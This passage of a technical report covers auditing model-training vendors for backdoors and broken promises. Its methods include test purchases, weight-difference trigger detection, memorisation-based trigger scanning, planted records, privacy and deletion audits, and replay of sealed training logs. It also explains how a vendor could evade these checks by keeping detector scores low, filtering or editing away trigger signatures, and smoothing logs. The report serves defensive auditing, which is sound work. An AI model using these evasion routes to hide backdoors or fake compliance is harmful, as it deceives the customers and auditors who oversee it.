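[ r(1 − r)/n + T(1 − T)p²/m + F(1 − F)(1 − p)²/k ] / J².

More purchases reduce only the first term. In the HIV example, the false positive rate came from 32 uninfected women, and uncertainty in that rate accounts for about four fifths of the variance. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate of 2.4 percent.

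If a vendor poisons 10 percent of its jobs and the test has the illustrative error rates, estimated from 14 clean and 14 poisoned reference models, the estimated poisoning rate would have a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points after 160 purchases. Even an unlimited number of purchases would reduce it only to 11.7. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines methods for calculating confidence intervals, most of which treat the test's error rates as known. An authority that treated them as known with so few reference models would overstate its certainty.

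### Errors that every purchase repeats

Buying more models averages out random variation between training runs, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the reference pool, because the authority compares every purchase with the same pool.

If the authority wrongly believes that an automated service flips training images at random, its clean reference models will differ slightly from what any honest customer would get. If this pushes an honest vendor's models over the threshold 60 percent of the time, the five-in-ten rule will flag that vendor 83 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. If the authority made more purchases and still flagged vendors when at least half the models exceeded the threshold, the wrong verdict would become almost certain.

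Conversely, if the threshold is too high, the test will miss the same faint backdoor on every purchase, and the authority may take a long run of negative results as strong evidence of honesty. Edwards and colleagues warn that the correction is valid only if the error rates are the same for the models under test as for the models used to measure them. The authority's own poisoned models may not resemble the vendor's, and its machines may not round numbers as the vendor's do.

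The authority can look for such mistakes by placing the same order with several unrelated vendors. If nearly all of them fail, the most likely explanation is a fault in the pool. The authority can also train some extra clean models on different hardware, keep them out of the pool and check how many pass. A second task with its own pool is a stronger check but roughly doubles the cost.

### Why a positive result is not proof of a backdoor

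Even a correctly measured distance may be due to short training or carelessness instead of a backdoor. Repeated positive results show that the distance is probably not due to chance, but a vendor that always stops training early will produce them as reliably as one that always plants a backdoor. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate the vendor, but accusing it of planting a backdoor requires further evidence.

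Much of that evidence can come from the model the authority already has. The table lists follow-up tests that should separate the main explanations. Some use measurements from the Szeged experiments, but the group did not test whether they can diagnose faults.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few passes | Train clean models for fewer passes | The delivered model is closer to these than to fully trained ones |
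| No adversarial training, or a weaker form | Measure accuracy on adversarial images | Accuracy is well below that of every clean reference model |
| A misunderstood instruction | Train models with likely mistakes, and order from other vendors | One mistake reproduces the difference, or other vendors' models differ in the same way |
| A semantic backdoor | Try unrelated images and inspect inverted ones | One class attracts a particular kind of unrelated image far more than in clean models |

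The test for early stopping has to cover two cases because the step size falls during training. A vendor that stops after 40 of 100 passes delivers a model trained mostly with large steps, while one that compresses the whole schedule into 40 passes delivers a more settled model. The authority can imitate the first vendor by saving intermediate versions of its clean models, but it has to do some separate short training runs to imitate the second.

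The backdoor test can use the fact that a poisoned model tends to assign unrelated images in general to the poisoned class. The authority would count how many unrelated images the suspicious model assigns to each class and compare that number with the results for the same class in the clean reference models. A model that is merely undertrained would probably spread its errors across more classes.

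If the unrelated images or the inverted ones suggest that fruit activates "horse", the authority should collect new pictures of fruit and count how many the delivered model labels "horse". If it labels 90 of 100 that way and the clean reference models label about 10, chance is not a reasonable explanation. The pictures must be new because a search through 100 kinds of image and ten classes makes 1,000 comparisons, and a few will look striking by luck.

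A positive result would show what the model does, but not why. For example, an employee might have mixed another customer's pictures into the wrong folder. Finding an innocent fault wouldn't clear the vendor either, because the same vendor could both stop training early and plant a backdoor. To find out who did what, an investigator would need access to the vendor's files and staff, or a record of the training run.

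### The cost of an audit

Berta and colleagues don't itemise their estimate of about 100 times the cost of training a single model, but their recipes roughly explain it. The milder adversarial training takes three steps to find each altered image, and each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With the step that updates the weights, this makes four times the work of ordinary training. A pool of 28 models therefore costs

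28 × 4 = 112 ordinary training runs.

The stricter version has ten search steps, so its pool takes as much computation as 28 × 11 = 308 ordinary runs. Training for 400 passes instead of 100, as in the CIFAR-10 recipe, raises this to more than 1,200. An estimate of 100 runs therefore suits the milder recipe at the ordinary length, and an authority that wants the stricter CIFAR-10 order should plan for considerably more. Adding 45 clean models to the milder pool, to reach the 59 needed for a 5 percent bound on false positives, would raise its total from 112 to 292 runs.

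The authority pays for the pool once and for the vendor's work on each purchase. If the vendor charges in proportion to computation, each order with the milder adversarial training costs as much as four ordinary runs. Ten purchases then cost as much as 112 + 40 = 152 ordinary runs, or about 15 per purchase. For 160 purchases the total is 752, or about 5 per purchase, and the orders cost nearly six times as much as the pool.

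These figures leave out staff, cover and follow-up tests. They also concern small image classifiers, for which even 1,000 training runs may be affordable.

### When a small chance of detection deters

An authority doesn't have to catch every dishonest vendor if the risk of being caught makes dishonesty unprofitable. Inspection games, which grew out of arms control, are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources facing someone who may break the rules. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections on things such as goods from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

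Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, derives the inspection rate at which cheating stops paying. In a simple case, an honest vendor gains and loses nothing, a poisoned job brings a gain G if it goes undetected, and detection costs the vendor L. If a share q of its jobs are inspected and every inspection finds the truth, poisoning a job is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. This is negative when

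q > G / (G + L).

If a backdoor is worth €50,000 to the vendor and exposure would cost it €5 million, the authority needs to test only about 1 percent of the vendor's jobs.

An imperfect audit weakens the threat, partly because it misses backdoors and partly because it punishes honest vendors too. If every positive result cost the vendor L, rightly or wrongly, the condition would become

q > G / (TG + JL).

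With the illustrative error rates, the authority would have to test about 1.4 percent of the jobs. When L is much larger than G, the required testing rate depends almost entirely on J. A test that flagged everybody would have a J of zero and would hardly deter anyone, because honest vendors would be flagged too. Follow-up tests before any penalty help by sparing honest vendors, provided the tests still confirm most real backdoors.

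False accusations also harm the authority. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) treat inspection as statistical testing extended to opponents who act strategically. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes their approach as having two steps: the inspector finds the best test for a given false alarm rate, then chooses that rate according to what each outcome is worth to both sides. An authority could set its threshold this way instead of maximising J.

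For deterrence to work, vendors have to know that the tests happen. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, points out that an inspector can announce a random inspection plan in advance, whereas the other side, having promised to obey, can't openly threaten to cheat. Without a binding announcement, the inspector would be tempted to stop inspecting once everyone obeyed, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Von Stengel shows that committing to the inspection rate can change behaviour even if the rate stays the same. The other side then obeys for as long as inspections remain, instead of cheating some of the time. Berta and colleagues likewise advise the authority to announce publicly that it uses mystery shopping.

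The announcement should not reveal when the budget has run out. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party can count the inspections and starts cheating after the last one. A vendor can't count test purchases it doesn't recognise, which gives covert buying an advantage over open inspection. The authority would lose this advantage if it published each purchase as it happened.

G and L are the weak point in all these calculations. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, say that such gains and losses can often be estimated only very roughly, if at all. They also reject using one technical detection target for several countries with different incentives, which the statistician Carl Bennett called looking for a technical solution to a political problem. Vendors' incentives differ too. Testing 1 percent of jobs might deter a company that wants to save on computing, but not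 one that has been paid millions to make a face-recognition lock open for a stranger.

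## Fine-tuned language models and services that keep the weights

Few customers pay to train a language model from scratch. They usually order fine-tuning, in which the vendor takes an already trained large model, called the base model, and briefly continues training it on the customer's examples. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) names OpenAI, Mistral and Microsoft Azure among the companies that sell this service. Many vendors then keep the weights, and the customer sends prompts to the finished model over the internet and gets text back. According to Jin and colleagues, customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service.

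A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, it calculates a logit for every token in the vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities, picks the next token and adds it to the text. Each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so in principle the authority could give two language models the same texts and measure the distance between their answers, as it does for image classifiers. But Berta and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a mystery-shopping audit for backdoors in language models.

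It is hard to predict how well the distance test would work. Honest fine-tunes start from the same base weights, so they may end up closer together than image classifiers that started from different random weights. But a poisoned fine-tune also starts from those base weights, and a short training run may not move it far from the honest ones.

### What the customer receives

The access that the vendor gives its customers determines how much of the distance test the authority can use.

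| Access | Distances available | Test inputs available |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Label distance | Training, test and random inputs |
| Probabilities or logits | All five, if the vendor returns a value for every token | Training, test and random inputs |
| Weights | All five | Also adversarial and inverted inputs, with new search methods for text |

If the vendor returns only text, the authority can count how often two models produce different next tokens. It must first switch off random sampling, because otherwise the same model may give two different answers to the same prompt.

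Probabilities reveal more, and the authority can almost recover the logits from them. If pᵢ is the probability of token i and zᵢ its logit, then

log pᵢ = zᵢ − c,

where c is the same for every token. The unknown c affects the cosine distance, but the authority can remove it by subtracting the average from each model's scores first. The Szeged group did not test this version, and it requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A vendor may return only the few most likely ones.

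The authority can also use the weights to construct inputs designed to expose a backdoor, but this is harder with text than with images. An algorithm can change a colour value slightly and see whether the result improves, but it can't change a token slightly, only replace, add or remove it. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which search for triggers in classifiers with few classes work poorly with vocabularies of this size.

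The authority also needs the base model to train a reference pool. If the base model is openly published, the authority can download it and fine-tune its own clean and poisoned versions. If the vendor keeps the base model secret, the authority cannot train reference models on trusted machines, however detailed the vendor's answers are. It could order reference models from the same vendor, but that would show only whether the vendor treats its customers alike. For a distance test, the authority should therefore order a fine-tune of an open model and ask for the weights, if the vendor offers that.

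### Reading a trigger from the change in the weights

With the weights of both the delivered model and its base, the authority can calculate exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar uses this change to find a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. In the experiments, the models answered questions about capital cities. When a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, a backdoored model correctly answered Lima, but it agreed with the user if the question began with "Quartz ledger:".

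A model that has learned to react to the token "ledger" should have changed unusually strongly in the places that process this token. For each of several weight matrices near the start of the network, the method takes the change that fine-tuning made in the suspect model and subtracts the change it made in a clean model with the same base. Call the difference ΔW. If x(k) is the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches the matrix, then

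σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

measures how strongly the difference acts on that token. The authority gets x(k) by running the base model, which it trusts, on the token after a few neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year".

The tokens with the highest σ are mostly the same in every fine-tune of a base model, backdoored or not. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range. The authority fine-tunes at least five more clean models, calculates σ(k) for every pair of them, and takes the mean μ(k) and the standard deviation s(k). The score of a token is

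z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

As a made-up example, suppose that σ is 3.0 for "the" and 0.9 for "ledger". If clean pairs average 2.9 for "the" with a standard deviation of 0.2, "the" scores 0.5. If they average 0.5 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.05, "ledger" scores 8 and ranks above "the" despite its lower σ. In three cases that Khilar analysed both ways, he found the trigger every time with the adjusted scores and never with the raw values. The method calculates scores at ten places in the network, keeps each token's highest, and reports the top-scoring token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

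Like the Szeged audit, this method uses the variation among clean models as its baseline. But it needs no poisoned models, and the clean models don't have to be trained on the task in the order, so one set could be used for many test purchases with the same base model.

Khilar settled the formula before inventing new trigger phrases to test it. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, 8 in SmolLM2-360M and 6 in GPT-2-medium. Chance can't explain this, since each model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. But several of the 14 models were repeat runs with different seeds, and the 14 contained only six different phrases.

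An authority that only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor can set a threshold at the highest score found in clean models. The original version of this test gave false positives when training recipes differed. Two of six clean models exceeded the threshold, by 5 and 6 percent, because Khilar had trained them with a quarter of the usual step size. Once each model's changes were rescaled to the size typical of clean models, none of the six exceeded the threshold, and every backdoored model in the test still did. But with only six clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 39 percent, by the same calculation as for the reference pool.

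Khilar worked alone and has tested the full method on only one synthetic task and one kind of misbehaviour, using models with at most half a billion weights. One in eight training examples contained the trigger, which is a high proportion for a vendor that wants to avoid detection. The method also fails against an attacker who trains the model to keep this particular score low.

Model size may be the most serious limit, because customers often fine-tune models with many billions of weights. Khilar quotes the final report of TrojAI, the US programme behind the backdoor-detection competition, which found that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" and works best on smaller models with reference sets. Khilar also cites another weight-based detector that ranked the poisoned model above the clean one in every pair at 1.5 billion weights, but in only 65 percent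 of pairs at 7 billion. Guessing would give 50 percent.

A high score also does not prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their base values, the backdoor still succeeded 97 percent of the time, so the method must be detecting a side effect of the training. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working but the method still identified its trigger. An authority could use such a result as evidence of what the vendor trained the model on, but would have to test the trigger to show what the model does.

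### Searching for a trigger by running the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that needs the suspect model's weights but no base model or clean fine-tunes. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The models often produced whole poisoned examples, trigger included. Software then looks for strings that recur in the output, cuts them into candidate triggers, and places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts. For each prompt it calculates

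γA + δH + ζD,

and averages the results. A measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of its output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. D is high when the model still considers its usual answer likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A working trigger tends to make all three low: the model processes it largely separately from the prompt, becomes more certain, and abandons its usual answer. Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

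Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence whenever a fixed trigger was in the prompt. It caught 36 of them. It also caught 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be about 20 percent. The largest models had 14 billion weights, far more than Khilar's.

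The final check is less general than the other steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for models that repeat a fixed sentence and another for models that write insecure code. An authority that doesn't know what a vendor's backdoor does would have to try several measures, and each would add some risk of a false positive.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The Szeged group's image backdoors also responded to inexact triggers.

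Semantic backdoors are a harder case because the trigger is a topic or situation that people can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test was simpler than Microsoft's full scan because it used a single sampling setting, but it suggests that a model may rarely reproduce a semantic trigger.

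Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find a semantic trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knew the bad behaviour, and they searched inside the model for the circumstances that caused it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The Szeged approach does not require identifying the trigger, which is a good reason to try it on language models.

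### Planted records

A customer that never sees the weights can still add recognisable examples, called planted records, to its own training data and later test what the vendor did with them. These records act as a harmless backdoor, and the customer checks whether the fine-tuned model has it.

Zhang and colleagues call their version vTune. The customer copies a small sample of its own examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each prompt and puts a signature phrase at the start of each answer. Another language model writes both phrases to suit the subject of the data, so that the vendor will struggle to spot the planted records. These records made up about half a percent of the data in most of the experiments. After the vendor has fine-tuned the model, the customer sends it prompts that contain the trigger and counts how many answers begin with the signature.

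A model that never saw the planted records should not produce the signature except by a lucky guess. Zhang and colleagues calculate how lucky the vendor would have to be. Let p be the chance of guessing the signature, N the number of planted records and r the share that must produce it for the vendor to pass. The p-value is the chance of passing without having trained on the records:

Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from rN to N.

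With r set at 10 percent, the p-values for seven datasets ranged from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵. The datasets included recipes, mathematics problems, medical exam questions and Japanese news articles.

These p-values exaggerate the evidence. The formula treats each match as a separate lucky guess, but all the planted records in an order have the same signature, so a vendor that guessed it once would match every time. The chance of passing is therefore close to p. In the recipe data, N was 50 and the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which implies a p of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate p by sampling 1,600 phrases, and they may have missed a likelier one. Even so, luck is not a plausible explanation for a match.

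Honestly trained models usually learned the signature. A version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion weights produced it for 61 to 100 percent of the planted prompts, depending on the dataset. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, ranged from 36 percent on the Japanese articles to 100 percent on several other datasets. The planted records had little effect on the models' performance on their ordinary tasks. Five planted records were enough to teach Gemma the signature even among 100,000 recipes, but one or two were not.

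Zhang and colleagues also ordered fine-tuning of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using 1,500 recipes or mathematics problems each time. All the planted prompts produced the signature. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a test purchase of a language model. The group concluded that OpenAI was performing the service as stated. The result shows that OpenAI trained the models on at least some of the data, but can't show that it used all of the data or added nothing.

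Jin and colleagues, whose own system checks the training computation itself, object that vTune catches only vendors that skip fine-tuning altogether and return the base model. Zhang and colleagues discuss a vendor that trains on a random part of the data, and argue that it is likely to miss too many planted records to pass. That depends heavily on the pass mark. With 50 planted records and a pass mark of five, the approximate chance that the vendor's share of the data includes at least five is:

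| Share of the data used | Chance of including at least five planted records |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 98% |

A vendor that trained on a fifth of the data would nearly always pass, so at these settings Jin and colleagues are close to right. Raising the pass mark would not help much, because a model that has learned the signature from five records is likely to produce it for all 50 prompts.

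The customer could instead divide the planted records into groups of five and give each group its own trigger and signature. If the vendor used half the data, about half the groups would have two records or fewer left, which was too few for Gemma to learn a signature. The share of signatures learned would roughly indicate how much of the data the vendor used. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and an authority would have to try it on its own models first.

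The method is also poor at checking how many passes a vendor made through the data. On four of the seven datasets, the models learned the signature reliably after one pass, so a vendor could stop after one of three agreed passes and still get a good result.

A missing signature doesn't prove that the vendor cheated. The model may have learned the signature badly, as Llama 2 did with the Japanese articles. Or the vendor may screen its customers' data for poisoning and have removed the records as suspicious, which is arguably part of its job.

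An authority that uses both planted records and a distance test must include the same planted records in its reference models' training data. Otherwise, an honest vendor's model will differ from the reference models because of the records the authority planted. The two tests complement each other because planted records will not reveal a backdoor that the vendor added.

Other researchers have used planted records to find out whether someone trained a model on their data without permission. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) review this work in *SoK* and find that most of the methods need only black-box access. Some use only the model's labels, and others use its probabilities. Methods that force a particular answer, as vTune does, tend to give clearer results than those that only make the model's answers unpredictable, but they are easier for a vendor to notice.

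### Testing a privacy claim

A vendor may also promise that a finished model will not give away individual training records. The usual formal version of this promise is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

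Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means strong privacy. With ε = 1, adding a record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Vendors usually achieve this by limiting each example's effect on each training step and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives a vendor a reason to add less than it promised.

A planted record can test the promise. The authority places some orders with the record and some without it, and then tries to tell from each model whether the record was in the data. If the test flags a share T of the models trained with the record and a share F of the others, the definition requires T ≤ e^ε F + δ. Rearranging gives a minimum for ε:

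ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F).

Suppose a vendor claims that ε = 1, and the authority places 100 orders of each kind. It flags 60 of the models trained with the record and 5 of those trained without it. Ignoring δ, the estimate is ln(0.60 / 0.05), or about 2.5. With so few orders, T could be as low as 0.50 and F as high as 0.11, but even those values give an ε of about 1.5, so the claim is almost certainly false.

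The authority can avoid most of these 200 orders by preparing many different records and tossing a coin for each to decide whether to include it in a single order. It then guesses from the finished model which records it had included. If δ is zero and ε is 1, the authority can expect to guess correctly for at most 73 percent of the records, because each guess has at most an e^ε / (1 + e^ε) chance of being right. If the vendor's claim were true, the authority would get at least 90 of 100 guesses right less than one time in 10,000.

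An audit of this kind can disprove a privacy claim but not confirm one, because somebody else might design a more revealing record. This limit matters especially for a service that returns only text. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one or two planted recipes left no visible signature, although the training had no privacy protection. An authority that tested such a model with single records would find nothing wrong. If the service also returns probabilities, the audit is more sensitive, because the authority can check whether the planted answer has become slightly more likely even if the model never writes it.

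Planting more copies of a record makes it easier to detect but weakens the conclusion about privacy. The privacy promise covers one record at a time, so for five copies the limit rises from e^ε to e^(5ε), or from 2.7 to about 148 when ε = 1. A vTune signature learned from 50 records is compatible with quite strong privacy for each of them. Du and colleagues found that audits based on forced answers still worked on models trained with so much privacy noise that their ordinary performance had severely declined. They were testing whether the audits would work despite the noise, but the result also shows that a visible signature alone does not disprove a privacy claim.

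### Testing whether a vendor deleted data

A customer may later ask a vendor to remove records from a model, for example because a person in them has withdrawn consent. Deleting the stored files isn't enough, since the model has already learned from them. The strict standard requires the model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the records. The vendor can meet it by training again on the remaining data, which is expensive, or try to adjust the existing model.

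To audit this, the authority includes planted records in its order and confirms that the signature appears. It then asks the vendor to delete those records and sends the triggered prompts again. This works well against a vendor that ignores the request. At the lowest rate Zhang and colleagues measured, 36 percent of triggered prompts produced the signature. Even at that rate, if the answers are independent, the chance that none of ten prompts would produce it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1 percent.

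The test should also catch a vendor that relies on further training on other data to make the model forget. Khilar trained 17 backdoored models for one more pass on clean examples, and the triggers still worked 99 percent of the time afterwards.

Hiding the signature is much easier than removing what the model learned. In another of Khilar's experiments, removing a single trigger token from each prompt before it reached the model cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 5 percent on average, without changing any of the six models. Khilar intended this as a defence, but a vendor could use the same filter to fake a deletion. The authority would see the signature disappear while the model kept everything it had learned from the records.

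A deletion request helps a vendor that wants to fake the deletion, because it lists the records that the authority will test. The authority can make faking harder by requesting the deletion of many ordinary records along with a few planted ones. It can also plant two groups of records with different signatures and request the deletion of only one group. After an honest deletion, only that group's signature should disappear. If both disappear, the vendor may have blocked everything that looked planted, or gone back to the base model.

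A vendor could still find the right signature and suppress only that one. If the authority had the weights, it could run the model without the vendor's filters, but the vendor might have edited the model itself to suppress the signature. Khilar tried such an edit, also as a defence, on the 17 backdoored models. It reduced the average success rate of their triggers from 100 to 14 percent and their accuracy on ordinary questions only from 87 to 82 percent.

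## Checking the record of training

With the tests described so far, an auditor infers from a finished model what the vendor probably did. If the vendor keeps a record of the training run, the auditor can also check the training itself by recomputing parts of the run. This gives much stronger evidence about the recomputed parts, but it requires the vendor's cooperation.

### Sealing the record first

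Training is a sequence of steps. Each step takes the current state of the run and a batch of examples and produces the next state:

(Sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) → Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ₋₁ is the state before step i and xᵢ is the batch. An auditor who has both can carry out the step and see whether the result matches the recorded one. The state includes more than the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, also save the optimiser's running averages, the position in the schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If the vendor left one of these out, the auditor's rerun could diverge even though the vendor was honest.

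Saved states, called checkpoints, take up storage, so the vendor saves one only every few steps, and the auditor starts from the nearest earlier one.

A dishonest vendor could wait to hear which steps interest the auditor and then write a clean record of those. A commitment prevents this. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing anything in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The vendor therefore hands over fingerprints during or straight after training and keeps the files. In Xia's system, ReplayAudit, the fingerprint of step i is

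cᵢ = hash(record i, ωᵢ),

where ωᵢ is a secret random number that stops outsiders from guessing the record by trying likely contents. Each record also includes the previous step's fingerprint, so changing one step would change every later fingerprint. The last one seals the whole run.

The auditor picks random steps to check only after the seal. If the vendor knew the choice earlier, it could do those steps properly and cheat on the others. The full design takes its random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes new ones at fixed times, so that neither side can influence the choice. In the version that Xia and colleagues tested, the auditor's side draws the numbers after the seal. The vendor then reveals the checkpoints and batches for the chosen steps. The auditor confirms that they match the fingerprints and reruns the steps.

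Matching fingerprints show only that the vendor has not changed the record since sealing it. The vendor may have sealed a false record, and the rerun is needed to detect that. In a test purchase, the authority also holds the original data, so it would notice a picture of fruit in a batch that should contain only its own photographs.

### Proof-of-learning and its successors

Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. The trainer saved intermediate states, and the checker repeated selected stretches of training, prioritizing those where the weights had changed most. Other researchers then found ways to forge such records, partly by exploiting the small mismatches that a checker must tolerate because of rounding.

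In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer must show which data produced the model, and it commits to its random seed in advance. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than other examples, and the checker also looks for this effect. If a checkpoint doesn't show it for the batches that supposedly came just before, the record is suspect.

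The systems of 2026 still recompute selected parts of the training. They differ mainly in how exact the comparison is and how much the auditor can see.

### The odds of a spot check

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor checks s steps at random. The auditor misses everything if all s checks fall on the N − k good steps, so

chance of a catch = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s).

With 200 steps and 10 checks, a single bad step escapes if it is among the 190 that the auditor leaves alone. The chance of a catch is 1 − 190/200, or 5 percent. Five bad steps all have to escape, which gives

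1 − (190 · 189 · 188 · 187 · 186) / (200 · 199 · 198 · 197 · 196) ≈ 23 percent.

For ten bad steps, the same calculation with ten factors gives 41 percent.

| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 41 |
| 20 | 66% | 21 |

One random check would almost certainly catch a vendor that mixed fruit into the "horse" class throughout training. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs, and a group of related CIFAR-100 classes adds about 2,500. A shuffled batch of 100 would contain about five of the added pictures on average, with a less than 1 percent chance of containing none.

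A vendor that knew about the check would tamper with as few steps as possible. It could alter the weights once, between two steps, and run the rest of the training honestly. Rerunning any later step would not reveal the change, because each would be a correct calculation from the altered weights. By the reasoning used earlier for inspections, a 5 percent chance of being caught deters such a vendor only if the penalty is more than 19 times the gain.

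The auditor does somewhat better than the table suggests, because it also reruns the steps between a checkpoint and the step it chose to check. Xia and colleagues calculate that for one set of five skipped updates in 200 steps, with a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks would cover at least one skipped update 55 percent of the time instead of 23 percent.

### Letting the vendor's own logs guide the checks

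ReplayAudit tries to improve these odds by looking first at steps that seem unusual. It audits LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The vendor logs the loss and the size of the weight update at every step and seals these figures with the rest. For the size of the update and for the change in loss since the previous step, the auditor calculates

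z = |v − m| / b,

where v is the step's value, m the median over the run and b a measure of the typical spread. It adds the two z-values and puts the 15 percent of steps with the highest totals into a priority group. That group gets about four fifths of the checks, and the auditor picks the rest at random from all the steps it has not yet chosen. The logs only decide where to look. A step fails if the rerun disagrees with the record.

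Let H be the size of the priority group, k_H the number of bad steps in it, and s_H and s_R the checks inside the group and in the second draw. The chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − [C(H − k_H, s_H) / C(H, s_H)] · [C(N − s_H − k, s_R) / C(N − s_H, s_R)].

In one 100-step run, the vendor used four times the ordered step size on five steps, two of which were in the priority group of 15. Suppose the auditor checks 10 random steps in that group, then 2 from the 90 steps still unchecked. The chance that the first 10 checks miss every altered step is 286/3,003, and the chance that the next 2 also miss is 3,570/4,005. Multiplying these gives about 0.085, so the auditor has a 91.5 percent chance of finding at least one altered step. Selecting steps at random from the whole run would take 37 checks to reach 90 percent.

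| What the vendor did | Bad steps in the priority group | Checks: random, guided | Median audit time: random, guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size × 4 on five steps | 2 of 5 | 37, 12 | 265 s, 135 s | −49% |
| Step size × 4 on ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20, 6 | 189 s, 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37, 46 | 265 s, 365 s | +38% |

In the last case, the guided audit used 15 checks on a priority group that contained nothing wrong. Skipped updates were also hard to spot in longer runs of a larger model.

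An authority should not expect these savings. Xia and colleagues used the known positions of the bad steps to work out how many checks to make, but a real auditor doesn't know those positions. They also timed all the audits on a single honest run of a model with 1.5 billion weights. In addition, the vendor writes the logs and could alter them. When the researchers replaced the telltale values in a 200-step run with smoothed ones, the guided audit needed 92 checks to reach a 90 percent chance of hitting a bad step, against 74 for random selection.

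The run was also very short. An audit of all 100 steps took 766 seconds because it checked each step separately and reran 395 steps in total, at about 1.9 seconds each. At that speed, rerunning all 100 steps once in order would take about 195 seconds, less than the random audit's 265, and would miss nothing. Sampling saves time in long runs, where the number of checks needed depends on the share of bad steps and hardly at all on the length of the run.

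The more useful result for an authority is that Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 training steps and got identical results, to the last bit, every time. They used the same type of GPU, the same software and settings that fix the order of arithmetic. The steps were 900 each on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B, openly published language models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Under these conditions an authority can require an exact match, which leaves no margin of error in which a vendor could hide a change. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vendor's training took 13 to 50 percent longer, and the increase was largest for the longest texts. Nearly all of it came from fixing the order of arithmetic, and the fingerprints added less than 1 percent.

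The group also ran one complete audit on a 100-step run of Qwen2.5-7B in which it had planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The ten random checks happened to include the last two faults. The audit stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the size in the rerun was 0.085. By then the audit had taken 145 seconds, equal to 40 percent of the training time. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both.

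### Checking inside protected hardware

ReplayAudit lets the auditor see checkpoints and batches, which a company whose main asset is a secret model would probably refuse to share. Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for that situation.

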